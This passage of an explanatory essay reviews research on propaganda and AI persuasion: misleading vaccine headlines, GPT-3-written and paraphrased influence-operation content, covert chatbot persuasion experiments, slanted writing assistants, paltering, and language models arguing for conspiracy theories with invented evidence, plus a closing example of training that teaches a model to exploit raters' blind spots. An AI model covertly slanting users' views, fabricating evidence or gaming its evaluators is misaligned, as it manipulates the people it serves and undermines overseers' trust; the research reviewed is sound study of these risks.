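They applied it to 13,206 links about COVID-19 vaccines that were popular on Facebook in the first three months of 2021. To estimate the effect of seeing each story, they ran experiments with 18,725 people in total, in which they showed participants headlines from 130 stories and measured whether they still intended to get vaccinated. Other people rated the headlines on qualities such as plausibility and political leaning. The researchers then used ratings and a language-processing model to predict the effect of each of the other headlines, and multiplied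 each prediction by the number of Facebook users who had seen the link.

They compared stories that fact-checkers had flagged as false with unflagged stories that still cast doubt on vaccines. The figures in the table come from CIDRAP (2024), an infectious disease news service.

| | Flagged as false | Unflagged but sceptical of vaccines |
|---|---|---|
| Views | 8.7 million | Hundreds of millions |
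| Effect on a person who sees it | Larger | Smaller |
| Estimated effect on vaccination intentions, per American Facebook user | −0.05 percentage points | −2.28 percentage points |

The unflagged stories therefore reduced vaccination intentions about 46 times as much as the flagged ones, even though each view had a smaller effect. Flagged stories accounted for only 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views of vaccine links. The most viewed link was a *Chicago Tribune* story about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after getting a vaccine. Its headline implied the vaccine was to blame, although the article said the cause of death was uncertain. The story had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged stories combined, according to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024).

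These results support the claim about reach but count against the claim about belief, because the false stories were more persuasive to those who saw them. Plausibility did not reliably predict a headline's effect. The only quality that did was how strongly the headline suggested that vaccines harm health.

The study is also less useful to a would-be propagandist than the 46-fold gap suggests. The *Tribune* story reached so many people partly because a well-known newspaper published it, and someone who posted a plausible essay on an unknown website would not have those readers. The story also offered a frightening anecdote but no argument, and the *Tribune* was presumably not campaigning against vaccines. The study therefore compares kinds of content that were already circulating, rather than two strategies available to the same campaign.

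The estimates also depend on several assumptions. People probably pay more attention to a headline in a survey than to one they scroll past, and the researchers predicted the effects of most links from the 130 they tested. Intentions are also easier to change than behaviour. In an analysis they called exploratory, Allen and colleagues estimated that as many as 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated if Facebook users had not seen the sceptical stories. None of these problems would easily erase a 46-fold gap, since most of them affect both kinds of story.

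### Removal and respectable sources

Moderation may explain part of the gap in reach. Allen told MIT Sloan that moderation focuses on the most blatantly false content. If Facebook removed flagged links or showed them to fewer people, the false stories got fewer views than they otherwise would have, though it is hard to say how many fewer.

Plausible slanted content probably escapes removal more often than crude propaganda. Fact-checkers look for false claims, so they find little to flag in a true but misleading headline. The Facebook study cannot confirm this, because it sorted stories by whether fact-checkers had flagged them. To test it, researchers would have to follow crude and plausible posts that began with similar audiences and count how many of each the platform removed or demoted.

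More is known about how slanted content gains credibility from respectable sources. Goel, Green and colleagues (2023), in *Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news*, give the example of a 2022 *Washington Post* headline, "Vaccinated people now make up a majority of covid deaths". People who shared anti-vaccine articles from unreliable websites were especially likely to share it. The headline was true, but it was misleading without the context that most Americans were vaccinated. Suppose 900 people in a town of 1,000 are vaccinated, and the disease kills 10 of them and 5 of the other 100. Two thirds of the dead were vaccinated, but vaccinated people had less than a quarter of the unvaccinated people's risk of dying (1.1% against 5%).

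Goel and colleagues looked for this pattern in news links that American Twitter users posted between May 2018 and November 2021. They picked out the mainstream articles most likely to be shared by users who also shared stories from sites known for publishing falsehoods. They then used software to reduce each article to simple statements of who did what to whom, such as "vaccines harm people". Statements common in false stories appeared significantly more often in the selected articles than in other articles from the same outlets. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for the politics of the people sharing the articles.

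The pattern suggests that people who want to promote a misleading story pick out true reports that support it. It does not show that respectable outlets spread slanted material made by propagandists, which the fourth claim requires. The study also did not measure whether anyone who saw the articles changed their mind. The pattern does help explain the reach of slanted content, because respectable outlets already have an audience, while fabricated stories start with a much smaller one. Goel and colleagues cite an estimate that 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposure to fake news sources.

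### Propaganda written by AI

AI could make plausible content cheaper to produce without making it more convincing. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test with GPT-3, a model now long out of date. In December 2021, the researchers took six articles from covert campaigns that originated in Iran or Russia, had GPT-3 write new articles on the same topics, and tested both sets on 8,221 Americans. One article claimed that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for a wall on the US-Mexico border.

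| What people read | Share who agreed with the article's main claim |
|---|---|
| No article on the topic | 24.4% |
| GPT-3 articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 articles from better-written instructions | 46.4% |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3 articles from better-written instructions, best of three on each topic | 52.7% |

GPT-3 was nearly as persuasive as the propagandists, and with some human help it was as persuasive or more so. The result with human help is probably too high, because the researchers chose the best articles based on their results in the experiment, and some will have done well by luck.

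The experiment compared two versions of plausible-looking propaganda and had no crude version, because the original articles imitated news reports. It does show that dubious claims can persuade readers when they look like news. Most readers probably knew little about these topics, and agreement with the original articles' claims almost doubled even though only 38.7% of readers found those articles trustworthy.

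*Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes another early experiment, in which 697 people tried to spot false tweets. They were slightly worse at recognising those written by GPT-3 (a score of 0.89) than those written by people (0.92). The gap is too small to give AI much of an advantage in being believed.

In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied a real campaign that switched to AI. DC Weekly, a website that was part of a Russian influence operation, posed as an American news outlet with invented journalists. Until September 2023 it copied most of its articles almost word for word, largely from the hyperpartisan American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state outlet RT. It then used GPT-3 to rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers could date the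 change because the operators sometimes published the model's notes by mistake, including one about the article's cynical tone toward the American government and NATO.

After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busiest earlier period, on a wider range of topics. Its operators no longer had to find articles that already had the slant they wanted. In a survey experiment, the new articles were about as persuasive as the old ones. Other changes at the site could explain some of the growth, and Wack and colleagues did not measure whether the site changed its actual readers' opinions.

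DC Weekly also mixed plausible content with crude falsehood. Its operators placed more than a dozen invented stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine, among rewritten news that made the site look like an ordinary newspaper. One story claimed that President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated it on social media. A plainly false story can therefore spread widely and gain respectable supporters if it first appears somewhere that looks respectable. Comparing crude and plausible messages one at a time would not show this effect.

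AI may also help campaigns repeat their claims. People are more likely to believe a claim they have met before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Campaigns have exploited this by posting the same text from many accounts, a method that *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* calls "CopyPasta". A language model can reword the message each time. Goldstein and colleagues expected rewording to make campaigns harder to detect and their posts look more like the views of separate people, but their experiment gave each person only one article on a topic, so it did not test the effect of repetition.

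### Supporters, attention and action

Most of these studies measure opinions, so they understate the effect of crude propaganda if its purpose is to mobilize people who already agree. Suppose the angry essay on tuition reaches 1,000 people who already stand at 5 on the 100-point scale. They can hardly become more opposed to free tuition, so the essay's measured effect on opinion is close to zero. But if it raises the share who write to their representative from 2% to 6%, it produces 40 extra letters.

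Political messages can change what people do. In *Political Persuasion in the Information Age*, Fisman, Li and Miao (2025) showed people short videos about a proposed security law in China. Nationalist videos that supported the law reduced the share willing to send the government critical feedback by 4.8 percentage points, or 42%. Videos that criticised the law raised it by 6.6 points. The experiment compared videos for and against the law, so it cannot show whether crude videos mobilise people better than subtle ones.

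The Singapore experiment hints that a crude message can work on certain audiences. The accusation of censorship made false claims less credible on average. But among people who believed that self-serving elites control science, the scientific-looking claims were associated with lower intentions to vaccinate when the accusation accompanied them, and with higher intentions when it did not. Kuru and Zhang call these results provisional because they come from small subgroups and some did not hold up in further checks.

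Crude messages also attract attention. China's "Wolf Warrior" diplomats became famous for posts such as one calling the Canadian prime minister a "running dog" of the Americans. *When does public diplomacy work?* (Mattingly and Sundquist, 2022) cites an estimate that such posts make up only about 5% of what Chinese diplomats write on Twitter, yet news outlets around the world report them. That coverage could influence which subjects people think and argue about, even if they reject the message. This is an inference, because the researchers measured opinions of China and the United States, not which issues readers thought important.

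In an experiment with 4,677 Indians, friendly posts about Chinese aid improved opinions of China by about a tenth of a standard deviation, even just after Chinese soldiers had killed at least 20 Indian soldiers in a border clash. Posts attacking the United States had no effect before the clash, and after it they made Indians think worse of the Chinese people and better of Americans. The posts differed in subject as well as tone, and aid to India matters more to Indians than China's quarrel with the United States does.

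Mattingly and Sundquist think that political pressure at home pushes some diplomats to write hostile messages, so Indian readers may not be their main audience. Hostile messages that rouse a campaign's supporters may also rouse its opponents. In Velez and Liu's experiments, people who read an attack on their opinion became more willing to make sacrifices for it.

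## What AI persuasion does outside the laboratory

A campaign that replaces slogans with plausible arguments still has to get people to read them. AI systems could make that easier, because many people already bring them questions and may not notice an argument inside a helpful answer. The closest test so far suggests that this kind of covert persuasion does little. A chatbot that covertly argued against its users' views for eight weeks barely changed those views, while one openly persuasive conversation changed them a great deal. The result doesn't rule out a small effect, which could matter if millions of people use systems that favor the same views.

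### What changes when an AI system does the arguing

A calm, well-researched essay for a single reader used to take someone hours to write. A language model can write one in seconds and then answer the reader's objections, so most of the remaining cost is in reaching the reader. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching voters, compared with $100 for traditional campaign methods. Saving a quarter to a half would help a campaign but would hardly transform politics.

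An AI system can also start from what the listener has just said. If the supporter of free tuition tells a chatbot that she worries about poorer students, its next reply can begin with that concern and leave out the arguments about taxes. This differs from fitting the argument to her age and party, which the experiments on tailoring found adds little.

People may also resist persuasion less when they think it comes from an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI chatbot and others that they were talking to another participant. In both groups, a language model wrote all the replies and always argued for the opposite of the participant's first opinion. Participants who thought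 they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more.

In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than people. Many said that an AI cannot really hold an opinion, or that its position is fixed in advance. Trying to win over a chatbot seems pointless, even to someone who may hope to win over a friend in a disagreement.

Since only the label differed, the studies are good evidence that the label affected both how much people argued back and how far they were persuaded, but weaker evidence that arguing less caused people to change their minds. Participants may also have assumed that an AI was better informed, or felt less embarrassed about giving way to one. In Velez and Liu's first experiment, people argued back against opposing arguments without coming to hold their opinions more strongly, so the two are only loosely related. Few people have much at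 stake in when they exercise, whereas a committed campaigner might argue back whatever the label.

People are sometimes right to believe that an AI won't change its position. MIT Sloan describes a study in which Boston Consulting Group employees tried to check a model's suggestions for a business case. The more they challenged the model, the more strongly it defended its original answer. A user who expects this and gives up early would behave much like Tomaino's participants.

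### Eight weeks of covert arguments

Most experiments on AI persuasion put people into a conversation whose whole purpose is to change their minds. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when the subject comes up by itself. The experiment lasted eight weeks and included 3,160 people, whom Kalla randomly divided into three groups:

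- The covert group used a chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally. It did not reveal that it was trying to persuade them.
- The ordinary group used an unmodified chatbot.
- The overt group used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Kalla registered the design in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a convenient result afterwards. The covert arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations and the overt conversation by 0.36. On a two-option question about the policy, these effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. If opinions on tuition had a standard deviation of 30 points on the 100-point scale, the covert chatbot would move people by about 1 point and the overt conversation by about 11.

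Suppose the policy were free tuition and the woman asked for help comparing student loans for her niece. The chatbot would compare the loans and perhaps add, as a covert argument, that free tuition mostly benefits families who would have paid anyway. If she asked only for recipes, it would have no occasion to argue. So the number of arguments people saw depended on what they used the chatbot for.

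This makes the small effect ambiguous. It is about 9% of the overt one (0.034 ÷ 0.36), which could mean that covert arguments moved people as far as the overt conversation did, but only about 1 participant in 11 ever saw one. It could also mean that nearly everyone saw them, some people many times, and they had almost no effect. If the first explanation is right, a slanted chatbot could be quite persuasive on a subject that people ask about constantly, such as an election in its final week, whereas under the second, even daily questions about the election might leave their opinions unchanged.

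Transcripts could help separate the two. A researcher would compare people who raised the policy in the covert group with those who raised it in the ordinary group. The covert arguments could not have influenced who first raised it, so the two sets of people should otherwise be alike.

The estimate is also uncertain because of chance. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and the difference between two groups would have a standard error of about 0.04. By this rough calculation, the true covert effect could plausibly be anywhere from −0.05 to 0.12, though adjusting for people's earlier opinions would narrow that range. Even 0.12 is only a third of the overt effect, so chance cannot explain the gap between the two effects.

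Timing may have favoured the overt conversation. It came after the period of ordinary use, so its effect may have been fresh when Kalla measured opinions, while some of the covert arguments were weeks old. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, effects shrank to about two fifths of their original size within a month. But a decline that large would still have left the overt effect at about 0.14, four times the covert effect.

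Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger AI poses to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. The experiment is good evidence against the common fear that an everyday assistant could covertly get a large share of its users to switch sides on an economic policy within two months. It is less informative about people who go to a chatbot to ask about politics, because they are attending to arguments that other users overlook.

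The experiment also cannot measure any slant that ordinary chatbots already have, because the comparison group used one too, and the slant would have affected both groups and cancelled out. The covert chatbot argued against each user's own view, so it pushed supporters and opponents of the policy in opposite directions, whereas a chatbot with a political leaning would push everyone the same way, including those who already agreed with it.

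### Slant without open argument

Experiments with writing assistants have found that AI can shift opinions without arguing. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side when it suggested how to continue their sentences. The assistant's opinion showed up in their posts, and they also leaned towards it in a survey afterwards.

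Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues later ran two similar experiments on other social issues, with more than 2,500 people. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's side, and most did not notice that its suggestions were biased. Warning people about the bias did not protect them. Similar suggestions had less effect when people only read them as fixed text. One explanation is that people who accept a suggestion end up with a paragraph under their own name, which they may then treat as a record of what they think.

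A chatbot can also slant a conversation by choosing what to emphasise. UW News' *With just a few messages, biased AI chatbots swayed people's political views* (2025) describes experiments in which Jillian Fisher and colleagues had 299 Democrats and Republicans form opinions on little-known policies and divide an imaginary city budget, with the help of a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot. Members of both parties who used an explicitly biased chatbot moved towards its slant. According to the article, the biased chatbots often tried to persuade people by changing how they framed a topic. A conservative chatbot could, for example, keep the conversation on public safety rather than attack spending on schools.

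Even a model with no assigned side may shift people's opinions. In *The AI's Poker Face*, 616 participants discussed the merits of feminism with an AI, and the version with no assigned side moved people in favour of feminism. Every participant talked to some version of the model, so part of this shift could come from spending time on the subject. The model's replies were almost always sycophantic, but sycophancy was not associated with how far opinions moved. This is weak evidence against sycophancy as a cause, because it varied too little for an association to be easy to detect.

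These experiments could suggest that hidden persuasion works better than open persuasion, the reverse of Kalla's result. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations about conspiracy theories, helps explain why an AI's openly persuasive aim may not matter much. One version of the AI was not told to persuade and simply supplied relevant facts and counterarguments. It reduced belief in the conspiracy theory by 11.6 points, about as much as the standard version, which tried to persuade. Only an AI that had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments did clearly worse. Roughly halving the length of the replies made no detectable difference.

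Telling participants that the AI would try to persuade them did not detectably weaken the effect either, but the estimate was imprecise, and the effect could have shrunk by as much as 6 points. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, which tested persuasion on policy issues in Britain in July 2026, found that disclosing the intention to persuade made a chatbot less persuasive. People may be more suspicious of an AI that takes sides in politics than of one that corrects a conspiracy theory. In either case, secrecy should not have made Kalla's chatbot less persuasive and might have made it more so.

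The difference is more likely due to how much attention the subject received. In the experiments on writing and framing, the researchers chose the subject, participants spent the whole task on it, and the survey came soon afterwards. Kalla's participants chose what to talk about and went about their lives for eight weeks, when they could hear other opinions. They also already had a view for the chatbot to argue against, whereas people in the budget experiment worked on little-known policies and an invented city.

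Which result applies in everyday life may therefore depend on the task. Someone who asks an assistant to draft a letter to her representative about tuition is much like the people in the writing experiments, but if she asks it about student loans, she is closer to Kalla's participants, because the policy is incidental to what she wants.

### Why large effects have not appeared in public life

Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems can now persuade people better than elite debaters can in text conversations. Two weeks after the American midterm elections of November 2026, Tadepalli asked in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) why nothing comparable had shown up in politics. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements but acknowledged that they were not very effective. Republicans did about 90% of the spending and lost heavily. If the advertisements had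 caused a late swing, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but in key races the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points.

This is reasonable evidence against a very large effect but a poor test of a small one. Republicans might have lost by slightly more without the advertisements, and polls with a four-point error couldn't detect a gain of half a point. The polls would also already reflect any persuasion that happened before the last interviews. Moreover, the large laboratory effects came from conversations with AI, whereas these advertisements were videos made with AI, which can't answer a viewer's objections.

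Text messages are a better comparison, since voters can reply to them. Tadepalli cites one campaign in which 1.7% of the voters it targeted responded to its chatbots, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. If such a campaign texts a million people, 17,000 reply and between 1,700 and 3,400 stay that long. A generous estimate would assume that everyone who replies starts out on the other side, and that the conversations change the answers of 21 in every 100 people, as Kalla's did. The campaign would then win over about 3,600 people, or 0.36% of the million.

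CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that campaigns used AI texting to hear from more voters than before, and only sometimes to persuade them. The response rate is therefore more useful than the election result for judging what these chatbots could do.

Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, had reached a similar conclusion in September. He thinks that persuasiveness is the easy part, that getting someone's attention is difficult, and that changing a view they already hold is even harder. On attention, Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a feature in the journal *Science*, reports that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk about politics with an AI.

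Participants in experiments have also chosen to take part. Tadepalli calls the studies "easy-mode persuasion" and suggests that people who volunteer do not hold their beliefs very strongly. Weak beliefs cannot be the whole explanation, since a civil paragraph weakened even firmly held opinions in one of Velez and Liu's experiments. But volunteers may well be more patient than other people, and someone who has agreed to read a chatbot's arguments cannot easily scroll past them.

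Outside an experiment, people hear from others besides the chatbot. Badouard (2026), in *« IA, dis-moi pour qui voter »*, points out that sociologists have doubted the direct power of the media since the work of Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld in the 1950s. In their account, people mostly adopt the opinions of those around them, and the media influence them indirectly, through "opinion leaders" who follow the news and discuss it with others. The supporter of free tuition might find a chatbot convincing, then hear her friends rebut its argument the next day.

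The same account allows for influence that experiments would miss. If everyone asks the same friend about politics and she gets her information from a chatbot, the chatbot can affect people who have never used one. Opposing campaigns with equally persuasive chatbots could also cancel each other out, changing many people's minds but leaving the totals the same. Such canceling is less likely to explain the midterms, because one party did most of the spending on AI advertisements.

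Repetition does not seem to overcome these obstacles easily. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) reports that people's convictions still depended partly on their initial opinions, even after repeated exposure to AI-written arguments. The people whose opinions changed more tended to trust AI more, to be agreeable and extraverted, and to enjoy thinking. The average effect could therefore be small even when the effect on people with these traits is larger.

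Poor measurement is the remaining explanation and the hardest to assess. Tadepalli asks readers whether they have ever seen an anonymous account with AI-written lines change anyone's mind. But readers would notice only the clumsy accounts, because a plausible, moderate comment would look like any other. Similarly, the influence operations OpenAI has exposed gained almost no audience, but the least competent operations may be the easiest to catch.

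Researchers have found it difficult to test covert persuasion in public. A University of Zurich team secretly used AI to argue with people on Reddit, then dropped the study after a backlash. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the researchers admitted breaking the rules but argued that the subject's importance justified it.

Attention has the most support of the four explanations. Kalla's overt group came from the same pool as the covert group, and their opinions changed substantially once they discussed the policy in a conversation. Resistance to AI arguments therefore cannot explain the weak covert effect. Competing messages may have weakened that effect further, but the experiment did not vary what else people heard.

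### A small slant shared by many users

Companies that run popular chatbots do not have to seek an audience, because users come to them. A Pew survey cited in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) found that about half of American adults use chatbots, and about 42% of those users search for information with them. Huxiu warns that even if each conversation has little effect, whoever controls these systems could gain a great deal of power if people come to rely on the same few to search, shop and read about politics.

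The systems might lean the same way without anyone intending it. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes a test in which six chatbots supported an existing policy about 70% of the time. When the researchers presented the same trade-off as a new proposal, support fell to about 34%. The chatbots showed no clear bias in advice about recipes and home heating. A preference for existing policy is easy to overlook, since advice to leave things as they are seldom sounds like propaganda. The supporter of free tuition would get a more sympathetic answer in a country that already has it. But these figures describe only what the chatbots recommended, and users may have ignored the advice.

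Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, provide evidence that users follow a common recommendation, at least about money. In July 2026 they randomly assigned about 4,000 Americans to receive information about inflation, a conversation of up to five minutes with an AI assistant, both or neither. People mostly asked about their household budgets, and the AI generally told them to cut back. The conversations changed how people's inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, although their understanding of economics stayed much the same. One household spending less has little effect on anyone else, but millions doing so at once would noticeably reduce shops' sales. Political opinions may be harder to change, because people who ask for help with a budget want to know what to do.

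Other evidence suggests that chatbots pull people in different directions. Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*, gave opinionated statements to five chatbots, and all of them tended to agree, though to different degrees. A chatbot that agrees with everyone might make both supporters and opponents of free tuition more confident, but it would not move the average opinion. Those chatbots are now several generations old, and a model can agree with its users on some subjects while leaning one way on others.

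A simple calculation shows how large the effect of a common slant could be:

people who switch = people reached × share who disagree with the slant × effect on each of them

Suppose a country has a million adults, evenly split over free tuition, and half of them use chatbots that all lean slightly against it. Of those 500,000 users, 250,000 support free tuition. If the slant changes the answers of 1 in 100 of these supporters, as Kalla's covert chatbot did, 2,500 people switch to opposing it. Support falls from 50% to 49.75%, and opponents lead by half a percentage point. The table compares this with three other cases.

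| Case | Supporters of free tuition reached | Effect in points | Net number who switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chatbots lean against free tuition | 250,000 | 1 | 2,500 |
| Same, but the slant reaches only people who search for information | 105,000 | 1 | 1,050 |
| Chatbots with three quarters of the users lean against it, the rest in favour | 187,500 | 1 | 1,250 |
| A chatbot argues openly with those willing to talk (73 in 8,000) | About 4,560 | 21 | About 960 |

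In the third case, 1,875 supporters turn against free tuition, but 625 opponents come to support it. A comparison of the first and last cases shows that the covert slant persuades more people than open argument because it reaches about 55 times as many, even though its effect on each person is only a twenty-first as large. One can therefore accept Kalla's finding that covert persuasion is weak and still worry that it could matter more in total.

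The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- Kalla's result for one economic policy applies to tuition, and to a slant in one direction.
- The slant has no effect on people who already agree with it.
- Nobody answers the chatbots' arguments, and their effect does not fade.
- People who switch do not persuade anyone else.

A sustained public debate would probably make the effect smaller, while Badouard's opinion leaders could make it larger. Users might also bring up tuition more often than Kalla's participants brought up their policy, especially before an election. The biggest uncertainty is the 1-point effect. If the true covert effect is zero, nobody switches. If it is 0.12 standard deviations, the top of the rough range, nearly 9,000 people could switch in the first case.

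A shift of a quarter of a point would decide only a very close vote, and it would be almost impossible to detect from election results. To have an 80% chance of detecting even a 1-point difference on an evenly split question, an experiment would need about 40,000 people in each of two groups, or fewer if researchers also measured opinions beforehand. AI companies have enough users for this, but secretly slanting political answers to measure the effect would invite the same objections that ended the Reddit study.

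## Telling persuasion from manipulation, and what limits each

Whether an AI system has done harm by persuading people depends on how it persuaded them and on whether they ended up with a better view. The number of people who switched isn't enough to tell. A chatbot that led 2,500 people to change sides on free tuition may not have wronged any of them, because it might have told them something true and important that they had never considered, and people reason partly so that good arguments can change their minds.

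### Giving reasons and getting around them

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) separate rational persuasion from manipulation in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. An AI system persuades rationally when it gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It manipulates them when it exploits their biases or misrepresents information in a way likely to damage their ability to decide for themselves.

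Manipulation can bypass a person's reason or work against it. Suppose the supporter of free tuition uses a chatbot to fill in a survey about university funding. If the chatbot preselects "introduce fees" and relies on her not noticing, it bypasses her reason. If it keeps warning her that her niece will never find a job unless universities get more money, it may frighten her into a view she would reject on reflection. But not every emotional appeal is manipulative, because feelings can be relevant to a decision. A true account of a student who dropped out because of debt, for example, may be a good reason to oppose fees.

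A fair process can still have a harmful outcome. In an example from El-Sayed and colleagues, someone accepts a good argument for giving a child a nutritious meal, not knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient. An unfair process can also have a good outcome, as when a chatbot tricks a smoker into quitting.

A message in a moderate style can be honest or manipulative. Politeness helps an AI system build trust, which makes people more receptive to both honest arguments and manipulation. Many persuaders also mix the two, like a fitness coach who cites medical research and then shames a client about his body.

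The hardest case is paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. Suppose ten facts bear on whether means-tested fees help poorer students, five on each side, and each should raise or lower a reader's odds by a factor of 1.5. A reader who starts at even odds and learns all ten ends up back at even odds. If she learns only the five that favour fees, her odds rise to 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1 (a probability of 88%), so she becomes far too confident even though she reasoned correctly from true statements.

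She mistakenly treated the five facts as a fair sample. If she had known the author would pick five favourable facts whatever the truth was, she should have stayed close to even odds until she heard from the other side. Readers expect this kind of selection from a campaign leaflet or a lawyer, but probably not from an assistant they have asked for a summary. The same five sentences could therefore be ordinary advocacy in a leaflet and manipulation in a chatbot's answer.

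### The case for welcoming AI arguments

In *Language models are persuasive*, the psychologist Stafford thinks the 2025 experiments on AI persuasion were good news, because he takes them as a sign that people respond to reasons. The chatbots persuaded by citing evidence and making arguments, as people do, and not with any magic words.

Stafford considers the objection that campaigns will feed false or slanted facts to their chatbots. He replies that people believe chatbots only because they trust them, and that a chatbot that keeps misleading people will lose that trust. He points out that people have been able to fill books with lies for thousands of years without gaining the power to convince anyone of anything. In the long run, he expects fact-checkers, conversation and events to favour whoever is closest to the truth.

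This argument is strongest on questions where errors become apparent. It also depends on people eventually noticing when a chatbot is unreliable, which may be difficult during a conversation. In the 2025 experiments, accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose.

### AI arguments for and against conspiracy theories

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI persuades better when it argues for the truth. In four studies, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with a language model that the researchers had told to argue for or against it. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false.

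The table shows the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | After arguments for the theory | After arguments against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

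Unless it was required to be accurate, GPT-4o was about as good at raising people's belief in a theory as at lowering it. Its normal safeguards made little difference, since it argued for the theory in 97% of conversations with or without them. The truth did have an advantage in producing large changes in belief. In the first study, 16% of people who heard arguments against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it.

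Participants did not seem to notice that the AI was misleading them. In the first study, they rated its arguments as stronger when it promoted the theory, although more than a quarter of its checkable claims were false. Their trust in AI also rose more than among people who heard the case against the theory. This is evidence against Stafford's view within one conversation, though he was describing what happens after people discover that a source is unreliable.

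Participants learned about the deception at the end of the study, when a second AI conversation rebutted the false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started, so the new beliefs were easy to reverse. However, everyone who needed the correction got it within minutes, while a person misled by a chatbot at home may never get one.

People were also more cautious about what they would say in public. In the fourth study, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. The proportion who would post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points after arguments against it, but rose by less than 9 points after arguments for it, whichever model made them. The study measured only stated intentions, because the researchers did not want anyone to spread the theories.

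All the participants began unsure, so the results may not apply to committed believers or firm sceptics. The studies also had no control group. Costello and colleagues relied instead on earlier work in which people who discussed an unrelated topic with an AI hardly changed their beliefs.

### What a truth rule can and cannot prevent

Instructing the AI to use only accurate claims cut its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about 60% and hardly affected its ability to argue against them. Part of the reduction came from the about 15% of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory, often because setting out accurate facts led it to argue the opposite. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations.

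Without the cases in which the AI changed sides or refused, the average rise would have been about 7.8 points instead of 4.6. The rule therefore seems to have lowered the rise by about 4 points by weakening the AI's arguments, and by another 3 by making it change sides or refuse. This split is approximate, since the AI probably kept arguing for the theories that were easiest to defend with accurate claims.

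GPT-5.2, a newer model, behaved as if it already had such a rule. The researchers had told all the models in the fourth study that they could invent evidence, but GPT-5.2 tried to promote the theory in only 21% of conversations. Belief fell by an average of 14.0 points among the people it was supposed to convince. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 complied in 88% to 97% of conversations, and between 41% and 89% of their claims for the theories were false. Companies can evidently build a capable model that resists such instructions, but most of the leading models in early 2026 followed them.

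A truth rule works well against conspiracy theories because a false theory has little accurate evidence in its favour. But both sides of the tuition fee debate can cite plenty of accurate figures, so a chatbot could follow the rule and still give the woman only the five facts that favour fees. Accuracy was a weak safeguard even for conspiracy theories. In the most accurate quarter of standard GPT-4o's conversations, arguments for the theory still raised belief by 11.5 points, almost as much as in the whole group.

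The rule applies to each claim separately, and checking claims one at a time doesn't show what the speaker has left out. Fact-checkers face the same problem with accurate but misleading headlines about vaccines. Such headlines are also harder to correct, because a correction has to supply missing context instead of rebutting a false statement. A stricter rule could require a chatbot to mention the facts that a well-informed opponent would raise, but someone would have to decide which facts those are.

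### Questions without a way to check the answer

A truth rule also offers little protection on questions that nobody knows how to settle. Researchers can check whether fees deter poorer applicants, but they can't check in the same way whether a decent society owes everyone a university education. A well-intentioned and very persuasive AI system could lead people to the wrong answer to such a question, and no later event would reveal the mistake.

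Training could make this more likely. Suppose a company wants its model to get better at moral philosophy, so it asks professional philosophers to rate the model's arguments and rewards the ones they rate highly. The model learns to produce arguments that philosophers find convincing, which will mostly be good arguments if philosophers are reliable judges. But if they share a blind spot, the model will learn to exploit it without anyone intending that, and the people best qualified to object to its arguments will think they are excellent.

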